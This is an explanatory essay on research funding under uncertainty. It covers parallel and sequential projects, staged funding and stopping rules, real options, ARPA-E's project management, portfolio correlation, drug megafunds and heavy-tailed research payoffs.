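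Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written for the US Air Force at RAND, a research organisation, examines when to run several projects at once. In his model, the case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out the numerical example from Nelson's 1961 paper on parallel R&D. Each prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which would cost another $50 million and take another 20 months to finish. A poor design would cost another $100 million and take another 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design, and picks a poor one only if no prototype reveals a good one.

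| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes is quicker than building one and, on average, cheaper. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves an average of $12 million.

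Scherer added the last plan in the table, which wasn't in the 1961 paper. Under this plan, the Air Force builds a second or third prototype only if the earlier ones disappoint. It has the lowest expected cost but takes the longest. Among these four plans, it is best if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Above that, the Air Force should build two or three prototypes at once.

### How many tries to make at once

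Suppose that each try costs 1 and has an independent 10% chance of success. The first success pays 30, and any others add nothing. If the funder makes all its tries at once, the nth is useful only if it succeeds and the other n − 1 fail. Its expected contribution is

0.1 × 0.9^(n − 1) × 30

The first try adds 3 to the expected payoff, the eleventh adds 1.05 and the twelfth adds 0.94. Each try costs 1, so the eleventh is the last worth making. Eleven tries have a 69% chance of producing at least one success, and their expected gain after costs is 9.6.

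The funder has to compare the cost of each extra try with how much it adds to the expected payoff. Making 28 tries would still produce a small expected gain overall, but the last 17 would lose money on average.

Scherer concludes that a funder should run more parallel projects when success is worth more and when each project is less likely to succeed. But once the chance of success is low enough, the best number of projects falls. If success is worth 30 times the cost of one project, the funder should run four projects if each has a 50% chance, nine at 20%, and eleven at 10%, but only eight at 5%. At 3%, even one project costs more than its expected payoff.

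A funder that made the same eleven tries one at a time, stopping at the first success, would need 6.9 tries on average. This would save more than a third of the cost of making all eleven at once. But if each try took a year, the search would last 6.9 years on average instead of one.

A third plan is to try a small batch of approaches, wait for the results, and try another batch if they all fail. To compare the plans fairly, the funder needs to discount future costs and payoffs. The table below uses a discount rate of 10% a year and assumes there are always more approaches to try.

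| Plan | Expected gain if a try takes one year | Expected gain if a try takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time until a success | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| A single batch | 7.8 (10 tries) | 4.8 (8 tries) |
| Batches until a success | 13.3 (4 tries in each) | 7.6 (5 tries in each) |

Trying projects one at a time works better than trying them in a single batch if each try is quick, but worse if each is slow. Running several batches in sequence works much better than either, because the funder avoids a long wait and doesn't pay for many tries that an early success would have made unnecessary.

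Scherer also found that plans mixing parallel and sequential trials did best. In one calculation, each trial cost $1,000 and had a 1% chance of success, and a success brought in $25,000 a year. The best single-year plan used 108 trials. A two-year plan, which allowed for up to 174 trials and took 1.42 years on average, was substantially more profitable, but a third or fourth year added little. Scherer notes that learning from failures strengthens the case for running trials in sequence, while the case for running them in parallel is stronger if a second success would also be worth something.

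All these calculations assume that the tries fail independently. Suppose they all rely on the same scientific idea, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every try fails, and if it is right, each has a 20% chance of success. A single try still has a 10% chance overall, but if the funder makes all its tries at once, only five are now worth making. A funder making them one at a time would stop after eight failures, because each failure is also evidence against the shared idea. Eleven teams using variations on one method are therefore a much weaker portfolio than the simple calculation implies.

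### Choosing a mixture of approaches

Real projects differ in their chances of success and their payoffs. *Simultaneous Search* (Chade and Smith, 2006) gives a method for choosing several at once when their results are independent and the funder will use only the best success. The method starts with the project that has the highest expected payoff, then repeatedly adds the one that most raises the value of the whole set. It stops when the next addition would gain less than it costs.

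They illustrate this with three options, whose payoffs are multiplied by 100 here. The first has a 10% chance of paying 100, the second has a 90% chance of paying 50, and the third is certain to pay 48. Someone who can choose two and keep the better payoff might pick the second and third, which have the highest expected payoffs. That pair is worth 49.8 on average, but the first and third are worth 53.2, because the first could pay 52 more than the third, while the second could pay only 2 more.

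Long shots still get less priority here than under Pandora's rule. Chade and Smith prove that someone who chooses all their projects at once should pick a set that is less ambitious, and no larger, than someone who tries them in sequence. A long shot that succeeds in a sequence saves the cost of the later projects, whereas a funder that starts everything together has already committed that money.

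### Evidence from real projects

The atomic bomb project is a famous case of parallel research. Scherer describes how US officials initially supported five ways of producing the bomb's nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941 but proved intractable, and officials cancelled the planned production plant less than a year later. If officials had pursued only centrifuges, the project would have lost those months.

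DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five into further experiments. Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely funders use parallel projects, and we can't tell from famous successes like nylon how often the extra projects waste money.

*Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies* (Ellerman, 2003) gives the case for concentrating on one approach. Dividing the money may leave every team too weak to succeed, and a project may do better when managers can watch it closely. Two independent teams with a 10% chance each have a 19% chance of at least one success, so the funder should back a single team if doubling its money would raise its chance above 19%. Ellerman still favours parallel work when experts don't know which approach is best, because the funder can compare the teams and each team can adopt what the others discover. Experts may resist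 parallel work for the poor reason that backing several approaches makes them look unsure.

*The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein 1962) drew on about fifty case studies of military projects and found that early plans were a poor guide to the final product. Only three of 24 weapon systems ended up with the engine their designers first chose. Klein's argument for delaying the choice depends on when better information arrives. If a funder could improve its estimates only by spending the full $100 million on a design, it would have to choose a design using its initial estimates. But if a cheap early stage would reveal much of what it needs to know, it could start several designs and choose among them later.

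Radar development fell somewhere in between. In ten of the twelve programmes that Klein and his colleagues examined, costs after the first full-scale test were several times the costs before it. Developing a second design up to that test would have added fairly little to the total cost, but the test would have missed many of the later problems.

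## Funding in stages and knowing when to stop

The option to stop after an early trial increased project B's expected gain, which was already positive, by almost half. A funder that pays for one stage at a time keeps this option throughout the project. This can make a project well worth funding even if it would otherwise lose money on average.

### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 5% chance of paying 1,500. A funder that commits all the money at the start expects to lose 25:

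0.05 × 1,500 − 100 = −25

Now suppose that the first 10 of the 100 pays for a test. The project passes 20% of the time, and passing raises its chance of success to 25%. A project that fails the test has no chance. The funder spends the other 90 only after a pass, so the plan is worth

−10 + 0.2 × (0.25 × 1,500 − 90) = 47

The test leaves the overall chance of success at 5% (20% of 25%). The funder is better off by 72 because it keeps the 90 four times out of five, which cuts its expected spending from 100 to 28.

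The gain from staging depends on how little the test costs compared with the rest of the work. If the test cost 60 and the rest cost 40, the staged plan would be worth only 7. The test's accuracy matters less than one might expect. If a pass raised the chance of success to only 9.3%, the plan would still break even, although the test would reject nearly two-thirds of the projects that would have worked.

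At each later review, the funder should ignore what it has already spent and compare the remaining cost with the remaining expected payoff. Without a test, this project needs a 6.7% chance of success to be worth starting. Once only 20 is left to spend, a 1.3% chance is enough to justify finishing it. It can therefore make sense to finish a troubled project that nobody would have started at those odds. But the estimate of the remaining cost may be wrong. A team that has asked for "another 20" at each of its last five reviews will probably need more than 20 this time too.

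### A rule for continuing

Expected commercial value allows for stopping at a few fixed points. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derived a rule for a funder that can stop at any time. In their model, the funder pays as it goes and receives the benefits only if it finishes the project. Each step reveals a little more about how large those benefits will be. The rule needs three numbers:

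- C is the expected cost of finishing the project.
- μ is the current estimate of the final payoff, before subtracting C.
- σ is the standard deviation of the payoff around that estimate.

The funder should continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y follows a normal bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The right side is the average of Y in the cases where Y is at least μ. It equals σ × φ(μ/σ) / (1 − Φ(μ/σ)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point on it. Roberts and Weitzman concede that the real justification for the rule is its proof, but it is easy to calculate. The table applies it to a project with 100 left to spend.

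| Standard deviation of the payoff | Lowest estimated payoff at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 200 | −104 |

With no uncertainty, the payoff has to cover the cost. In the last row, the funder should continue even if it expects the finished technology to be worth 100 less than the one already in use, because that estimate could rise. If it didn't, the funder would stop before the end and avoid that loss.

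Roberts and Weitzman assume that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so the cutoff changes as the project advances. Suppose the project in the last row has an estimated payoff of −50, which is above its cutoff of −104. If the estimate hasn't changed after the funder has spent 52, the cutoff will have risen to −50 and the funder should stop, even though nothing has gone wrong. A very uncertain project therefore needs good results to keep its funding. By contrast, if σ is 50 and the estimated payoff is 80, the project can continue as long as the estimate holds, because its cutoff falls as the remaining cost falls.

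A funder that can choose the order of the work should start with the steps that remove the most uncertainty per dollar. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a new aircraft, where wind-tunnel tests on small models reveal a lot and cost little compared with the rest of the programme.

The rule works badly for many long shots because it assumes that a small amount of new information changes the estimate only slightly. Roberts and Weitzman say that projects with sudden breakthroughs need a different analysis. The project with a 5% chance of 1,500 has an average payoff of 75 and a standard deviation of about 327. With that standard deviation and a cost of 100, a funder following the rule would fund any project with an average payoff above about −311, including this one. But if the funder learns nothing until it has spent all the money, this project loses 25 on average.

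### Synthetic fuels from coal

In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the rule to the US government's decision in 1980 about whether to subsidise the development of liquid fuel from coal. They thought spillovers could justify a subsidy, because the first company's plant would show the whole industry whether the process was profitable.

One study considered a $10 billion programme to build three to five full-sized plants for making fuel from coal, each using a different process. It assumed the programme would reduce the standard deviation of the estimated cost by $10 a barrel. If the results were good, an industry producing a million barrels a day would follow ten years later. At a discount rate of 5%, a government that had to commit to the whole programme at once should go ahead only if it expected coal fuel to be about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil.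 If it could stop at any time, it should start even if it expected coal fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil.

The estimated cost of coal fuel was about $44 a barrel, including $10 for likely cost overruns, which was $14 more than oil at $30. The programme would fail the test if that gap persisted. But if the cost of the coal rose in line with the price of oil and other costs stayed the same, oil prices would have to rise by only 1.5% a year for the programme to be worth starting. Weitzman and colleagues concluded that it was worth starting under a range of plausible conditions, but that the government should drop it after a disaster or if expectations stayed the same for some time.

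The $10 estimate of removable uncertainty is the weakest part of the calculation. The researchers had to infer it from published remarks and conversations with energy specialists, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the programme removed only $5 of the standard deviation, the highest acceptable gap would fall from $11 to about $2.50, whereas doubling the programme's cost would reduce it only to about $5. The acceptable gap also depends on the number of chances to stop. With a single review at the end of the programme, it was less than half as large as with continuous review, though the researchers suspected that three or four reviews would be almost as good as continuous review.

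### When waiting is better than investing

Weitzman and colleagues left out when to start. A funder that is unsure about a project can also wait, which makes sense if useful information will arrive even without funding the project.

Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use a model that Robert Pindyck published in 1993 to compare two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. In the model, a firm knows what a finished project will pay but is unsure how much it will cost to finish. Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the firm, for example from the price of materials, and resolves whether or not the firm invests. The firm can resolve the rest only by doing the work, just as a drug company has to run a trial to learn whether a drug is effective.

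If a firm can learn about a project's cost without investing, more uncertainty about that cost makes waiting more attractive, because the cost might fall without the firm spending anything. But if the firm can learn only by investing, more uncertainty makes investing more attractive, because the firm can finish the project if it turns out to be cheap and abandon it if it turns out to be expensive.

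In the special case where all the news comes from investing and the firm doesn't discount the future, it should invest as long as the expected remaining cost is below

C* = (1 + σ²/2) × V

Here σ measures uncertainty about the cost. If σ = 0.4, the total cost has a standard deviation of about 29% of its expected value, and C* = 1.08 × V. The firm should therefore start a project that pays 100 if it expects the work to cost no more than 108. If the expected cost is exactly 100, the project is worth 2.8.

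The special case ignores delay, and a long delay matters much more than an 8% allowance. Crouzet and Eberly's *Supplemental appendix* (2026) gives the equivalent threshold for a firm that discounts the future and faces no uncertainty. If a project pays 10, the discount rate is 5% per period and the firm can spend at most 0.1 per period, it should start only if the remaining cost is below 3.6. At that cost, the payoff is about 36 periods away.

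US data loosely fit the theory that uncertainty encourages research while discouraging other investment. Since 1950, the quarterly correlation between investment and output among private companies and non-profits, after removing long-run trends, has been 0.73 for equipment and structures but only 0.45 for R&D. R&D spending even rose as a share of output in several recessions, including those of 2008 and 2020. Uncertainty usually increases in a recession, so this pattern is consistent with the theory.

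The data don't prove that this is the reason, however, because a correlation with output doesn't show how firms respond to uncertainty. Crouzet and Eberly also mention two earlier explanations of R&D's stability. Research may displace less production during a recession, or firms may find it expensive to change their research spending quickly. The gap is also less clear among listed companies when investment is measured relative to existing capital. The correlations were then 0.26 for R&D and 0.37 for equipment and structures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bansal, Croce and colleagues found in *Uncertainty-Induced Reallocations and Growth* that higher uncertainty in the US economy went with a shift of resources away from R&D-intensive capital, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty encourages research overall.

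The distinction is still useful for a single project. Suppose another laboratory will publish the result of the 10-unit test in a year. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth 57 / 1.1 = 51.8, compared with 47 for running the test today and getting the result at once. If the other laboratory needed two years, the two plans would be worth almost the same. Waiting looks worse if a competitor might take the market in the meantime, or if the other laboratory is also waiting.

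### Why stock-option formulas fit research badly

The right to continue a project resembles a call option, which lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price on a future date. The owner uses the option if the share is worth more than that price and otherwise lets it lapse. Economists call the equivalent right in a project a real option. Some analysts go further and value research with the Black–Scholes formula, a standard formula for options on shares:

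Value = S × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + v²/2) × T] / (v × √T), and d₂ = d₁ − v × √T

For a share option, S is the share price, K is the fixed price, T is the time until the owner must decide, r is the interest rate and v is the volatility of the share price. For a research project, the analyst uses the present value of the expected payoff as S and the cost of continuing as K.

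The project with the early test has an expected payoff of 75 and costs 90 to continue. Suppose the test takes a year and the interest rate is zero. At a volatility of 50%, the formula values the right to continue at 9.8, which is less than the test's cost of 10, so the funder would reject the project. At 60%, the value is 12.8 and the funder would accept it. The true value is 0.2 × (375 − 90) = 57.

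An analyst could make the formula give 57 by raising the volatility to about 246%, but the formula would still be wrong if the costs changed. If continuing cost 400 instead of 90, the right to continue would be worthless, because even a project that had passed the test would return only 375 on average. With the same volatility, the formula would still give about 42.

Black–Scholes assumes that a share's price moves continuously, without jumps, but the expected payoff of this project stays at 75 for a year and then jumps to 375 or falls to zero. The formula also assumes that investors can keep buying and selling the share to offset the option's risk, which is why their attitudes to risk don't affect the result. Nobody can trade a half-finished fusion reactor this way, and it has no market price from which to measure volatility.

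These objections are weaker for a project like an undeveloped oil field, whose value depends largely on the price of oil, which is traded every day. For a project with a few decisive tests, it is better to list the possible results and work backwards, as in the calculation that gave 47. Many funders use the idea of a real option without calculating anything. *Methods for Employing Real Options Models to Mitigate Risk*, a dissertation on government research contracts, describes officials who fund several competitors in stages and know they are using real options, but often have no tools for finding the best decision.

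### Setting the stopping point in advance

People don't always follow the right rule for stopping a project, even when they know it. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more money into a failing project because of the money, time or reputation already invested in it. Outsiders can find it hard to identify because finishing a disappointing project is sometimes the right decision. One defence is to write down at the start which results would end the project.

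Staff at X, a research laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, spend most of their time trying to prove themselves wrong, according to a 2016 talk by its head, Astro Teller, reported in the World Economic Forum's *2 ideas Google walked away from* (2016). X's Foghorn project tried to make fuel from seawater. Its leader explains in X's *Three Things I Learned from Turning Seawater Into Fuel* that good stopping criteria are easier to choose at the beginning, before a team has invested much money or emotion. Without them, a team may be tempted to do the easy work first because it feels like progress.

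Foghorn's criterion was to produce the equivalent of a gallon of petrol for $5 within five years. The team chose this figure because fuel at $8 a gallon would have been competitive in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, and distribution, marketing and profit would add about $3. After two years the likely cost was closer to $15, according to Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change*, and petrol had fallen to about $3. The project's leader led its closure, well before the five years were up. X had to fund the project to learn the likely production cost, but it would have learned about the fall in petrol prices anyway.

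A cost target is useful because the team can't easily reinterpret it later. Other X projects ended for reasons that left more room for judgement. X wanted a device that could collect drinking water from air for $0.01 a litre. It closed the project despite promising progress because proving that the device could meet its criteria would have taken a lot more work (X, 2022). X also ended City Snorkel, which made personal respirators, because they weren't a radical enough answer to air pollution. According to X's *Break on through to the other side*, ending the project made room for more and better ideas. That is a reasonable ground for stopping a project that might work, if money or staff are scarce.

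More recently, X closed Blixt, an attempt to build a cheap fusion reactor. *Worth a Shot* (Forkin, 2025) reports that the team found its approach wouldn't work. These accounts all come from X, its staff, or reporters relying on what they were told by them. They show how X decides, but they can't show how often it stops a project that would have succeeded.

### How ARPA-E manages its projects

Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research. By March 2026 it had given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities that lobbies for the agency's funding. ARPA-E agrees milestones with each team and reviews its progress every quarter. Programme directors, the technical staff who oversee the projects, can then change the milestones, budget or timetable, or end the project.

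The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* uses data from the agency's first six years that Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed. Directors rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed critical milestones and might not recover. The table shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
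|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects had a better rating a quarter later, so a rule that ended every project after two red quarters in a row would have stopped some that were about to improve. The National Academies add that such a rule could end a project because its lead researcher was briefly ill. But the table may make red projects look healthier than they were, because a project that the agency has ended gets no further rating, and a project can turn green because its director replaced a milestone it missed. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted.

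Ending projects early was ARPA-E's strongest power, but it did so with only 25 of 440 completed projects, or 6%. The average project gained $200,000 in funding and half a year in time. This could be a sign of escalation, but changes of director provide some evidence against that. If directors were protecting projects they had chosen themselves, their successors should have been quicker to end them. About 70% of the projects changed directors at least once, and Goldstein and Kearney found no relationship between a change of director and early termination, although 25 terminations are too few to rule out a modest effect.

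A later paper, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that the agency's staff often changed projects, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Responding to poor performance limits losses, but if a few projects produce most of the value, the agency may gain more by expanding a project that is doing unexpectedly well than by trimming several that are doing badly.

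They also found that projects whose budget or timetable the agency had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves may have harmed the projects. To tell which, the agency would have to spare some struggling projects from cuts, ideally chosen at random, and see how they turned out.

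### Stopping projects that would have worked

Any sensible stopping rule will end some projects that would have succeeded. Suppose an approach has a 25% chance of being workable. If it is, each year of research has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough worth 600, with no sign of progress before then. Each year of research costs 15. The funder chooses how many years to keep paying without a breakthrough. The table ignores discounting.

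| Maximum years of funding | Share of workable projects stopped before a breakthrough | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 24.8 |
| 4 | 41% | 32.5 |
| 8 | 17% | 19.2 |

The best limit is four years, even though it ends 41% of the workable projects too early. After four years without a breakthrough, the chance that the approach is workable has fallen from 25% to 12%. A fifth year would return 14.4 on average, less than it costs. Waiting eight years would save more of the workable projects, but the funder would spend too much on unworkable ones. So if a funder abandoned a project that later led to a famous invention, that is only weak evidence that the funder's rule was wrong.

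How long a funder should wait for a breakthrough depends on the payoff and the speed of the field, so no single deadline suits every field. If the breakthrough were worth 1,200 instead of 600, the funder should wait up to eight years. If a workable approach had only a 5% chance of a breakthrough each year, four years without one would be weak evidence against the approach, which would still have a 21% chance of being workable. But the next year would then have only about a 1% chance of a breakthrough, so the breakthrough would have to be worth about 1,400 to justify the cost.

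Milestones can reduce this problem if they measure something that workable projects achieve sooner than unworkable ones. A milestone that only measures whether a team is on schedule penalises slow teams even when their ideas are good. According to the National Academies, the economist Gustavo Manso argues that strict rules for ending failing projects suit incremental improvements, while exploring new approaches requires tolerance for early failure and a long time horizon. A firm stopping rule is compatible with his argument if the funder bases it on what the team should have learned by the deadline and doesn't require early commercial results.

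Pausing a project keeps open the possibility of restarting it, but the interruption can also do harm. Smith School of Business' *Innovation in Dangerous Times* describes research in which steady R&D spending increased the quantity of a firm's research output by 5% to 10% and improved its quality by up to 30%. Those figures are for spending across a firm, so they don't measure the effect of interrupting one project. Some of the harm comes from losing people who know the work, so a funder can reduce it by keeping the team together after stopping the project, and by keeping good records. X published Foghorn's research and analysis in 2016, as X's *The Foghorn Collection* explains, to help others who were looking for a carbon-neutral fuel. Another team can build on that work if cheaper equipment or more expensive petrol ever makes seawater fuel worth reconsidering.

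## How many projects to fund, and how much risk a firm can bear

Stopping projects early limits what a funder loses on each one, but most long shots will still fail. Funding more of them can reduce the risk of ending up with nothing. How much this helps depends on whether the projects fail for separate reasons and on how unequal the successes are.

Funding more projects doesn't raise the expected gain on any one of them. A risk-neutral funder should fund every project that is worth its cost, however many there are, and has no reason to add a poor one just to have more projects. The number of projects matters more to a funder that is risk-averse, has borrowed the money, or needs a success to stay in business.

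### Independent projects

If n independent projects each have a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, a funder needs 59 projects for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The average number of successes is n × p, and its standard deviation is √(n × p × (1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the spread relative to the mean:

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

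| Projects | Chance of at least one success | Spread relative to the mean | The same, with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 436% | 436% |
| 20 | 64% | 97% | 166% |
| 59 | 95% | 57% | 148% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 36% | 142% |
| 600 | over 99.99% | 18% | 139% |

The second and third columns assume independent projects. A funder needs four times as many of them to halve the relative spread. Even a large portfolio can lose money. If a funder paid for 150 independent copies of project B, which costs 10 and has a 5% chance of returning 400, it would need four successes to cover its costs and would fall short about 5% of the time.

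### Projects that fail together

The last column of the table shows what happens if each pair of projects has a correlation of 0.1, meaning that their outcomes tend slightly to go the same way. If the correlation is ρ, the relative spread becomes

√((1 − p) / (n × p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 150 projects, the spread is 142% of the mean, about the same as for nine independent projects. If all 150 were independent, it would be 36%. Even an unlimited number of projects would only reduce the spread to 138%.

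Projects with a correlation of only 0.1 can still share a serious weakness. Suppose all 150 projects rely on one scientific idea that has a 34.5% chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 14.5% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, and the correlation between any two is 0.1. But the chance that all 150 fail is 65.5%, compared with 0.05% if they were independent.

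The correlation alone doesn't determine the risk of complete failure. In a standard model of loan defaults, a shared influence raises or lowers every borrower's chance of default by varying amounts, instead of switching it on or off. If the 150 projects behaved that way, with the same correlation of 0.1, there would be about a 19% chance that all of them would fail. A funder therefore learns more by asking what could make all its projects fail than by estimating an average correlation.

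Correlation also makes very good results more likely. If the shared idea is right, the funder can expect about 22 successes. Overall, the funder has a 24% chance of at least 20 successes, compared with less than 1 in 10,000 if the projects were independent. *Beyond Picking Winners* finds the same pattern in simulated venture capital portfolios based on 9,255 deals. Correlation barely changed the average number of successes, but it made portfolios less likely to have a few successes and more likely to have a very large number. The researchers assigned the deals' chances of success themselves, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

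Public research funders usually ignore correlation between projects. They score proposals one at a time and fund them in order of score until the money runs out, according to *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* (Buzzacchi, 2022). Buzzacchi doubts the common view that portfolio thinking would lead these funders to choose riskier projects, since how much a risky project adds to a portfolio's risk depends on what else is in it. An agency may not need to diversify at all if other agencies are funding different approaches, because the combined result is what matters to society.

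### The megafund

A private investor can't rely on other funders in this way. The best-known plan for pooling private money is the megafund, which Fernandez, Lo and Stein (2015), in *Frequently Asked Questions About Megafunds*, trace to their 2012 paper. A megafund would own stakes in many early drug projects and raise much of its money by selling bonds. Bondholders accept a limited return in exchange for being paid first, and shareholders get whatever is left. The plan's main attraction is the size of the bond market. In 2014, US bonds were worth $39 trillion, while the venture capital industry had $157 billion to invest.

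*Can Financial Engineering Cure Cancer?* (Fagnan, Fernandez and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with a drug project that costs $200 million and has a 5% chance of producing a drug worth $12.3 billion ten years later. Nobody would lend to this project alone, because it would have a 95% chance of failing to repay them. But a fund with 150 such projects, costing $30 billion in total, could promise bondholders $24.6 billion in year ten. Two successes would cover that, and if the projects are independent, the chance of fewer than two is 0.4%. The bonds would raise $16.8 billion, and shareholders would provide the other $13.2 billion. The shareholders' expected return would be 17.8% a year, compared with 11.9% if the fund didn't borrow.

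The fund in this example would be much riskier if its projects' outcomes were correlated. Fagnan and colleagues calculate that with a correlation of 10%, the fund would need 600 projects and $120 billion to be equally safe. They use the model of loan defaults, where the 10% is the correlation between hidden scores that determine success, and the correlation between outcomes would be only about 2.6%. If the fund kept to 150 projects, its chance of default under the same model would be about 10%, 25 times what the bondholders expected.

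The researchers also simulated more realistic funds, using records of 733 cancer drugs that had entered trials. The fund in this table buys drugs before or during Phase I and normally sells those that reach Phase II.

| | Shares only | Shares and bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Drugs reaching Phase II | 63 | 103 |
| Shareholders' average yearly return | 7.9% | 9.1% |
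| Chance that shareholders lose money | 15% | 19% |
| Chance that shareholders earn over 15% a year | 18% | 34% |

The safest bonds paid 5% a year and the riskier ones 8%, and the fund repaid both in full more than 99% of the time. Shareholders earned slightly more on average than they would have without the bonds, but took more risk. In the original 2012 simulations, a $15 billion fund that bought 100 drugs in Phase II did better, returning 11.4% a year to shareholders.

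A government could make the bonds safer by guaranteeing part of the debt. In one version of their model, Fagnan and colleagues replaced some of the shareholders' money with bonds and added a $1 billion guarantee. The riskier bonds defaulted 2% of the time without the guarantee and 0.4% of the time with it. The guarantee cost only $10 million on average, but at least $429 million in the worst 1% of cases. Insurance against rare disasters typically has a low average cost, but the estimate here depends on the model being right about how rare the disasters are.

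The original simulations assumed a 20% correlation between the prices at which the fund could sell its drugs. A general fall in prices would reduce what the fund earned from its successful drugs, but if many of its drugs relied on the same mistaken biology, few might succeed.

Sellers may also offer the fund their worst projects, because they know more about them than the fund does. *Cancer megafunds with in silico and in vitro validation* (Yang, Debonneuil and colleagues, 2016) modelled funds that held 150 projects and promised bondholders 8.5% a year. In all but the first row of this table, half the projects have no chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance.

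| Fund | Chance of default on the bonds | Bondholders' yearly return | Shareholders' yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hopeless projects, one pool | under 0.1% | 8.5% | 27.1% |
| Hopeless projects in one pool | 1.6% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Hopeless projects spread evenly over six pools | 6.5% | 7.8% | 17.5% |
| Hopeless projects concentrated in some of six pools | 19.9% | 5.9% | 27.7% |

Half the projects are hopeless in both of the last two rows, but shareholders, who may include the managers, earn 10 percentage points more a year when managers know which projects are hopeless and conceal it. The managers can pack those projects into a few pools, each with its own bondholders, who bear the losses. Yang and colleagues recommend testing projects independently before the fund buys them and showing investors the results. Their assumption that spending 30% of the fund's money on testing would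 detect 95% of hopeless projects is a guess, and in their model better testing also helps dishonest managers.

Fernandez and colleagues answer the worry about correlation by arguing that a megafund has a strong reason to seek variety. A fund that already owns drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would reduce its risk more by adding stem-cell or immune therapies than by buying another drug of the same kind. They concede that a fund covering several diseases would be safer still, but think investors would find a cancer fund easier to understand. In response to the worry about poor projects, they point out that their simulations chose drugs only by stage of development, so skilled managers could do better. A megafund could also drop failing drugs quickly, whereas a small company with one or two drugs tends to continue until the money runs out because its employees' jobs depend on those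 drugs.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that a fund could find 150 good projects that don't share the same weaknesses. Fernandez and colleagues themselves ask whether there are enough researchers and projects, whether one organisation could manage so many, and whether it could sell half-developed drugs when its debts came due. Growth can also lower the quality of what a fund buys. The 2012 proposal cites a finding that venture capital returns were highest for funds of $100 million to $250 million and declined above $500 million.

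In October 2015, the existing businesses closest to a megafund were companies that buy royalties on drugs. The largest, Royalty Pharma, managed $8 billion and had borrowed against its royalties, which shows that investors will lend against a pool of drugs. But it bought royalties only on drugs that were approved or in Phase III, after most of the failures had happened. Lo said he had no plans to start a megafund because his expertise was in finance. Researchers had meanwhile adapted the megafund design to rare diseases and to investments that pay out when people live longer.

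### When one success outweighs the rest

The megafund example assumes that every success is worth $12.3 billion. Real successes vary so much that a funder can have plenty of them and still miss most of the value. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, suggest that the payoffs follow a Pareto law:

Chance that a success pays more than w = (m / w)^μ

Here m is the smallest possible payoff from a success, and μ controls how quickly larger payoffs become rare. They estimate μ at about 1.3 to 1.5. When μ is below 2, the standard deviation is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from past results tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

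Quadrupling the number of projects then no longer halves the spread, as it usually would. When payoffs follow a Pareto law with exponent μ, the typical error in an average of n successes shrinks in proportion to 1 / n^(1 − 1/μ). Halving it takes 8 times as many successes if μ is 1.5 and about 20 times as many if μ is 1.3.

Suppose μ is 1.3 and a funder has 150 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success. At least one will almost certainly succeed, but the portfolio has only a 7% chance of containing one of the most valuable 1% of successes, which account for 35% of the expected payoff. The funder would need about 6,000 projects to raise that chance to 95%. Most portfolios of 150 will therefore earn less than the expected amount, even if the funder estimated every probability correctly.

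Few companies kept records of what their research had earned, so Sornette and Zajdenweber estimated μ from film revenues, arguing that success in both research and film depends on talent, investment and luck. In 1993, the top film, *Jurassic Park*, took over $868 million, almost 40 times as much as the film in 100th place. Film revenues are weak evidence about laboratory research, but a Pareto law with μ between 1.3 and 1.5 would give the top 10% of successes between 46% and 59% of the total, close to what Scherer and Harhoff found for drugs and venture capital. Their figures for patents are higher and would imply a μ just above 1.

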